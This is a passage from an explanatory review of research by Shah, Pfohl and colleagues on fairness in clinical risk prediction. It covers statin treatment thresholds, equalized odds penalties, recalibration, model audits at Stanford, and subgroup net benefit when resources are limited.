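| Patients chosen partly by lot, to equalise error rates | 2.6 | 8.9 |

Treating everyone in group A would raise its true positive rate from 43% to 100% but do more harm than good. The lottery that satisfies equalized odds leaves both groups worse off than the plain threshold does.

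### Standard training against the alternatives

The example assumes perfect calibration, which real models lack. Pfohl and colleagues therefore tested the argument on data from 5,802,865 patients in the Optum insurance claims database, aged 40 to 75, with no cardiovascular disease or earlier statin prescription. Estimated ten-year ASCVD risk was 10.5% for women and 12.0% for men. It ranged from 8.3% for Asian patients to 13.6% for Black patients, and was 25.3% for patients with chronic kidney disease.

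The ten-year outcome was unknown for about 82% of the patients because they left their insurer, died of something else or started a statin. Pfohl and colleagues gave extra weight to patients with known outcomes, and the most weight to those who resembled the patients with unknown outcomes. This works only if patients with the same recorded features have the same risk, whether or not their outcomes are known. That assumption may not hold, because doctors prescribe statins to people they consider at high risk, sometimes for reasons that insurance claims don't show. Pfohl and colleagues used the same weights for training and evaluation, so an error in them would not show up in the results.

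The first experiment compared standard training with three alternatives: separate models for each group, penalties on differences in AUC or prediction error between groups, and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to improve AUC or error in the worst-performing group. It grouped patients by sex, race and ethnicity, combinations of these, and whether they had diabetes, kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis.

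Standard training usually gave the highest AUC in every group. Separate models came close in the larger groups, while the penalties and DRO typically did substantially worse. Some of the alternatives were better calibrated for some groups, so separate models and AUC-based DRO occasionally produced slightly more net benefit at the fixed thresholds. Those gains disappeared once Pfohl and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration. No method beat standard training on calibrated net benefit for any group, whether the trade-off between benefit and harm corresponded to a threshold of 7.5% or 20%.

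The second experiment added a penalty for equalized odds, with λ between 0.01 and 10. As λ rose, the AUC fell in every group and the error rates converged. At the highest values, scores clustered around the average risk, so the model overestimated risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. If nearly every patient scores about 11%, doctors using a 7.5% threshold treat almost everyone in every group and those using a 20% threshold treat almost no one, so error rates are nearly equal across groups. The equalized odds model of Foryciarz and colleagues similarly overestimated risk at the 7.5% threshold and greatly underestimated it at 20%.

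Heavy penalties clearly reduced net benefit in every group. Most of the loss came from miscalibration, and adjusting the thresholds recovered most of it. But the adjustment also undid the equality in error rates, which then varied across groups at least about as much as under standard training. A hospital that adjusted the thresholds would still have a model with a lower AUC because of the penalty.

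The standard model overestimated risk in every group, and light fairness penalties, with λ at 0.01 or 0.056, improved its calibration, which somewhat weakens the case for standard training. Net benefit hardly changed, though it may have risen slightly at the 20% threshold. Pfohl and colleagues had expected standard training on a large dataset to produce calibrated scores for each group, but it did not, even with more than three million patients in the training set. They concluded that developers should not assume that such models are calibrated. Recalibration is a more direct remedy than a fairness penalty because it does not change how patients are ranked.

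The main finding therefore concerns standard training followed by a correction, and the correction was unusually easy here because Pfohl and colleagues estimated the calibration curves from the test patients themselves, about 1.45 million people. A hospital would have to estimate them from its own earlier patients. Foryciarz and colleagues had difficulties with 2,562 people, which suggests that the benefit for small groups could be much less certain. As in the research group's earlier experiments, the choice of network settings also somewhat favoured standard training.

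### Training directly for net benefit

A model meant to maximize net benefit could in principle be trained on it directly instead of on prediction error. But net benefit changes only when a patient's score crosses the threshold. A small adjustment to the model usually moves no one across, so it doesn't show the training algorithm which direction is better. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) replaced the abrupt step at the threshold with a smooth curve, so that each patient counts as partly treated, to a degree that rises with the score. They started from a standard model and made the curve steeper in stages until it approximated the real decision.

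Smooth Net Benefit did not consistently help. In data on 3,781 people from the Framingham heart study, it reduced the net benefit of a logistic regression from 0.0967 to 0.0948 at a threshold of 10%, and from 0.0515 to 0.0481 at 20%. Gorgels and colleagues also tested it on 44 general-purpose datasets, with net benefit rescaled so that 1 is the maximum. For logistic regression, the average rose from 0.567 to 0.577, but the confidence interval for the increase just included zero, and the gain disappeared with smaller training sets. For XGBoost, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, standard training scored 0.675 and every version of Smooth Net Benefit scored slightly less.

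Logistic regression gained most on the datasets where XGBoost outperformed it by the widest margin. A simple model cannot fit every patient well, so focusing its training on those near the threshold can help. A flexible model can fit more patients well, so it needs this focus less. Gorgels and colleagues did not compare groups of patients, so their results support standard training as a way to reach good decisions overall but do not show whether it is fair.

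### Conditions on the result

Pfohl and colleagues limited their conclusion to cases where recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group. If diagnoses are biased, as in Paulus and Kent's cancer example, a model can match the records perfectly and still misjudge a group's risk. More data of the same kind would not expose the error. Pfohl's team recommended finding out how the error arises and evaluating the model against a substitute outcome without that error.

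They also assumed that doctors can treat everyone above the threshold. This is reasonable for statins but not for a clinic with a fixed number of places, which has to raise its threshold and turn away patients who would benefit. Those patients may come disproportionately from one group. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) considers a lower threshold for the worst-served group, although this would reduce the total benefit.

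The argument for a single threshold also depends on the trade-off between benefit and harm being the same in every group. Pfohl and colleagues call this a strong assumption and suggest that the analysis could account for the preferences of groups or individual patients. They also assume the same 27.5% reduction in risk for every patient, though statins may work better for some patients than others.

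Even when all these conditions hold, a calibrated model can serve a group badly. Suppose a model could not distinguish patients in group A and gave each the group's average risk of 7%. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody would reach the 7.5% threshold, and the group would lose the whole net benefit of 4.1 per 1,000.

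## Shah's position on fairness and how it has been tested, 2020–2026

The statin studies assessed fairness by who benefits from a treatment decision. Shah had publicly argued for this view in 2020, before the group had a way to measure the benefit.

### What Shah said in 2020

In Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail*, an interview article about the fairness-penalty study, Shah named three ways to deal with an unfair risk model. Developers can adjust the algorithm, a hospital can keep a human in the loop to make sure each group is treated fairly, or the hospital can abandon the algorithm. Shah warned that adjusting the algorithm might make it worse for everybody, and said the right choice depends on how the unfairness arises.

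Shah also distinguished an error in estimating an outcome from an error in deciding who gets a benefit. His example was a US programme, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, that gave extra care to high-risk patients. The provider chose patients by predicted healthcare costs. The predictions were unbiased, but cost was a poor measure of need, and Black patients had to be much sicker than white patients to qualify. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, trace the gap to factors such as unequal access to care.

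Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs but $1,500 to a Black patient's, because the Black patient gets less care for it. If the programme admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $12,000, white patients qualify with six illnesses and Black patients with eight. Recalibrating the model for each group would not change this, since its cost predictions are already correct. Shah said it might be "wishful thinking" to assume that correcting an estimate also corrects who benefits.

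According to Chakradeo and colleagues, developers resolved the disparity by revising the algorithm so that it no longer relied on cost. This technical fix changed what the model predicts rather than adding a fairness penalty, which fits Pfohl's advice in the same interview to formulate the problem carefully. It is weaker support for keeping a human in the loop, an option that none of the group's studies from 2018 to 2022 tested. The statin studies assumed that doctors follow the threshold exactly, so they cannot show whether a doctor's judgement would make treatment fairer or less fair.

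Shah also accepted different cutoffs for different groups. Shah said that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimate risk for East Asian patients, and that doctors therefore often prescribe statins to them at a cutoff other than 7.5%. The 2022 net benefit analysis later supported using different cutoffs to correct for miscalibrated scores, but it did not by itself justify treating groups at different levels of actual risk.

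"East Asian" may also be too broad a group for a single cutoff. The equations appear to underestimate risk for Korean women, so raising the cutoff for all East Asian patients would deny statins to some who need them.

### The 2022 policy brief

Shah, Pfohl and Foryciarz addressed policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (September 2022). They recommended incentives for participatory design, in which developers incorporate the views of patient advocacy groups and civil society organisations. They also wrote that some settings may need a legal requirement to keep a human in the loop, and that it may be right to avoid using an algorithm that does not promote health equity.

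They wrote in the brief that no technical solution to unfairness in clinical models avoids a loss of accuracy, and cited the penalty study. That study does not support so broad a claim, because it tested only penalties, a few of which had helped some groups. Elsewhere in the brief, they wrote more cautiously that fairness techniques "can" degrade performance and may work in some contexts.

The claim also does not account for recalibration by group. Foryciarz and colleagues had already found that this improves risk estimates at the 7.5% threshold, and it does not change the ranking of patients within each group.

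### An audit of two models at Stanford

Meanwhile, the group's hospital colleagues were checking models for use with patients. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models that estimate the risk of dying within a year, one supplied by Epic, a medical records company, and the other built by Stanford. Doctors use such models to decide which patients to talk with about the care they want near the end of life. Shah was the paper's senior author and Pfohl a co-author.

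The auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care, because waiting to see who died would have taken too long. They counted a "no" as the outcome. They then compared error rates and calibration by age, sex, and race and ethnicity, and by sex combined with race and ethnicity.

Neither model performed differently for men and women. But among cancer patients in hospital, Epic's model flagged 28 of the 105 whom doctors considered at high risk, and only 2 of 22 Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "other". It flagged none of the 13 men in that group. Doctors considered nine times as many of these men to be at high risk as the model's scores implied, compared with three times for all patients. Checking by sex alone or ethnicity alone would have missed how poorly the model performed for these men.

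However, this result could be due to chance, because the numbers are small and the auditors compared dozens of subgroups. If the model's true detection rate for these men were 27%, it would still miss 13 in a row about 2% of the time. Some of the 13 may also have been repeat admissions of the same man. The outcome is also uncertain, because the doctors might have overestimated these patients' risk. Lu and colleagues thought it more likely that the model underestimated it, since the doctors had judged similar shares of Hispanic and other cancer patients to be at high risk.

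Stanford's own model flagged 70 of 79 high-risk cancer patients and showed no such gap for Hispanic patients in oncology. The comparison somewhat favours Stanford's model because doctors could see its flags when they answered, and one of the two oncologists occasionally looked at them.

The audit took an average of 115 hours of work per department in three departments, over eight to ten months. Lu and colleagues recommended that hospitals require audits before deployment, but cautioned that a good result does not guarantee fair treatment, because fairness also depends on how people use a model. Of the ten clinicians and programme leaders they surveyed, two made the same point. Six described a fair model as one that performs similarly across demographic groups, a view close to the one that research by Shah's group had questioned.

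### How Stanford reviews AI before using it

Soon after becoming chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, Shah said in Becker's Hospital Review that discussions of AI tended to focus on whether it was fair and whether it would increase disparities (*‘Whenever there’s chaos, there’s opportunity,’ says Stanford Health Care chief data scientist*). He was spending those months trying to prove that AI was useful. Around the same time, he told Stanford Medicine that hospitals needed guidelines with "fairness and equity at the forefront".

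*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024), on which Shah is senior author, describes an assessment for fair, useful and reliable AI models (FURM). Stanford Health Care requires this assessment for every AI system proposed for use there. Reviewers first simulate how useful a model would be given the staff available to act on its output, project its costs, and look for ethical problems. Later stages cover installation, a trial run in which staff do not see the output, and monitoring.

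Reviewers examine fairness mainly through interviews with developers, clinicians and patient representatives. They ask whether the training data represent the hospital's patients, whether the model might work better for some groups, and whether it might disadvantage patients in other ways, such as by raising their costs. The first six assessments raised these concerns, among others:

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Concern |
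|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | 1,400 | The project aimed to miss fewer cases among non-white, non-male patients, but most of the patients it reached would be white |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | 5,800 | Most patients would be white, so the hospital would need to monitor effects on minority groups |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | The training data came from patients who had gone to the emergency department, so the model might favour people who readily seek care |
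| Detecting a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | 150 | Other patients might have less access to heart tracings |
| Improving documentation and billing codes | 35,000 | Patients might pay more out of pocket |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | 2,700 | Nobody had tested the model in a clinical setting |

Only the arterial disease and documentation projects moved to implementation. Callahan and colleagues attribute the decisions on the heart attack, cancer and sepsis projects to their cost or small number of patients, not to fairness. Hospital leaders tended to accept an ethical concern if staff could monitor its effects or remedy it by changing how they used the model. None of these projects is therefore an example of Shah's third option, abandoning a model because it is unfair.

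The interviews resemble the participatory design that Shah, Pfohl and Foryciarz had recommended, but Callahan and colleagues credit other work for the method. They base the ethics review on a framework by the Stanford physician and ethicist Danton Char and colleagues, and cite Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues for the questions on equity. The link to Shah's research is clearer in the simulations, which draw on a 2023 study of net benefit under limited resources by Karandeep Singh, Shah and Andrew Vickers.

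Interviews can identify groups that a statistical audit would leave out. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reported on three later FURM ethics reviews of tools meant to reduce unnecessary laboratory tests, detect a rare heart condition and prevent readmissions. The 28 patients, clinicians and developers interviewed named 11 groups at risk of unfair treatment, most of them defined by social or medical circumstances. Of 73 published studies of fairness in healthcare AI, by contrast, 90% defined groups by demographic traits, 19% by socioeconomic ones and 14% by clinical ones. Only data on outcomes can show whether the harms that interviewees expect actually occur.

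More recently, Shah has focused on whether a model is worth using at all. In Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care*, Shah said that a model's benefit depends on the workflow around it and on whether staff have the time and resources to use it. In the Scottsdale Institute's undated *CAIO Viewpoint*, Shah called the biggest risk "shiny-object syndrome", in which organisations chase a new tool without asking whether they should. In October 2026, Shah was among 16 Stanford scholars who advised the US Food and Drug Administration on regulating medical devices that use generative AI.

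### When an ideal model performs unequally

An audit that compares groups needs some idea of how a good model would perform. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, working without Shah, addressed this problem in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025). They considered an ideal model, which gives each patient the true probability of the outcome given the information it uses. They found that even this model generally performs unequally across groups, because groups differ in how risk is distributed among their members, and that neither more data nor a better algorithm removes the difference.

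They used causal graphs to work out which fairness criteria an ideal model can be expected to meet.

| How the groups differ | Calibrated in each group? | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' features differ, but the same features mean the same risk | Yes | Not in general |
| The outcome is more common in one group, but looks the same in everyone who has it | If the model uses group membership | If the model ignores group membership |
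| The same features mean different risks for other reasons | If the model uses group membership | Not in general |

The middle row is the most surprising: the more accurate model has less equal error rates. Suppose 5% of women and 20% of men have a disease, and a test is positive in 80% of people who have it and 10% of those who do not. A positive test then means a 30% risk for a woman and a 67% risk for a man. A model that ignores sex, trained on equal numbers of each, gives everyone with a positive test a score of 53%. If the treatment threshold is 50%, doctors treat all of them, and the error rates for women and men are identical, but the treated women's actual risk is well below the threshold. A model that uses sex scores these women at 30%, so doctors no longer treat them. The true positive rate falls from 80% to zero for women and stays at 80% for men.

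Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual audit. The auditor reweights the whole population to match a group on some variable, such as patients' features or risk scores, then compares the model's performance in the reweighted population and the group. If the gap disappears, the difference in that variable explains it. In US census survey data, differences in features explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for predicting income than for predicting public health insurance. However, the gap can also disappear when the model fits poorly, so its disappearance does not prove that the model serves the group well.

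Calibration is a better guide, but it fails if the data disproportionately leave out people who develop the disease. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in a group develop a disease, and 50 of them never see a doctor and are missing from the records. The records then show 50 cases among 950 people, or 5.3%. A model trained on these records will predict 5.3% for people whose real risk is 10%, and it will appear perfectly calibrated when checked against the same records.

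Whether this happens depends on why people are missing from the data. If inclusion depends only on recorded features or group membership, an ideal model that uses both stays calibrated for everyone. If inclusion depends on the outcome, calibration fails, and it can fail differently in each group if inclusion also depends on features or group membership. Nobody can distinguish between these cases using only the records, so Pfohl and colleagues want auditors to state their assumptions about how patients entered the data.

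Pfohl and colleagues cite both earlier statin studies for the premise that accurate prediction can serve every group when doctors can treat everyone above the threshold. Like Shah in 2020, they treat fairness as a property of a decision's effect on outcomes rather than of the model.

### When there is not enough treatment for everyone

The premise about treating everyone matters a great deal. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Jose Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues cite the Stanford group's 2022 analysis but object that it optimised predictions for each group without comparing how much the groups benefited or considering limits on resources. Ordinary net benefit is poorly suited to that comparison. If doctors treat nobody, it is zero in every group, although groups with more disease are worse off. They therefore use

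subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

where p is the share of the group that has the outcome and λ is the proportion of harm that treatment prevents. A group in which nobody has the outcome scores 1 if nobody is treated.

They tested the measure on patients in UK Biobank, a large British health study. One model selected people for a diabetes prevention programme, with figures given per 10,000 people:

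| | White patients | Asian patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 9,801 | 9,380 | 421 |
| Programme guided by a model that includes ethnicity | 9,808 | 9,435 | 373 |

Asian patients lost 32 of their 55 points of improvement when the model left out ethnicity. Choosing 5% of people at random also narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but left both groups worse off than having no programme.

When places are unlimited, maximizing total benefit doesn't conflict with helping the worst-off group, because total benefit is a weighted average of the groups' benefits and doctors can use the best model and threshold for each group. The two goals conflict when places run short. For lung cancer screening, the best threshold would select 4.8% of people for a scan. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues capped the number at 3% and then at 1%, and varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth of people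 and for everyone else.

At the 3% cap, switching from the policy with the highest total benefit to the one best for the most deprived fifth raised that fifth's benefit by 4.2 points per 10,000 and lowered the overall average by 0.8. At the 1% cap, the figures were 2.8 and 0.7. The overall loss looks small partly because the average includes the most deprived fifth's gain. At the 3% cap, the other four-fifths must have lost about 2 points per 10,000 on average. Whether that exchange is fair depends on values and can't be settled by calibration or total net benefit. The 2023 study by Singh, Shah and Vickers had examined limited capacity, but not how to share it between groups.

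### How fairness metrics compare

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. Only 19 of these metrics were designed for healthcare. They rated equalized odds "inadvisable" because it combines two error rates and is therefore hard to interpret, though they considered the two rates useful if reported separately, side by side. The Stanford group's results would also suggest avoiding equalized odds, but for a different reason. Matos and colleagues approved of equal calibration in principle, provided that researchers also show a calibration curve for each group.

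They differ from the Stanford group on two points. They recommend comparing AUCs across groups, although Pfohl and colleagues had shown that AUCs can differ between groups even with an ideal model. They also see a use for demographic parity, which the Stanford group had rejected for heart disease risk in 2018. Demographic parity doesn't depend on recorded outcomes, so it avoids treating them as the truth when they reflect unequal access to care. That would apply to a programme like the one Obermeyer studied.

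Matos and colleagues prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group to equality between groups, and they want fairness measures to reflect what happens to patients. Only one of the 63 measures, subgroup net benefit, did so, and they considered it promising but in need of more testing.
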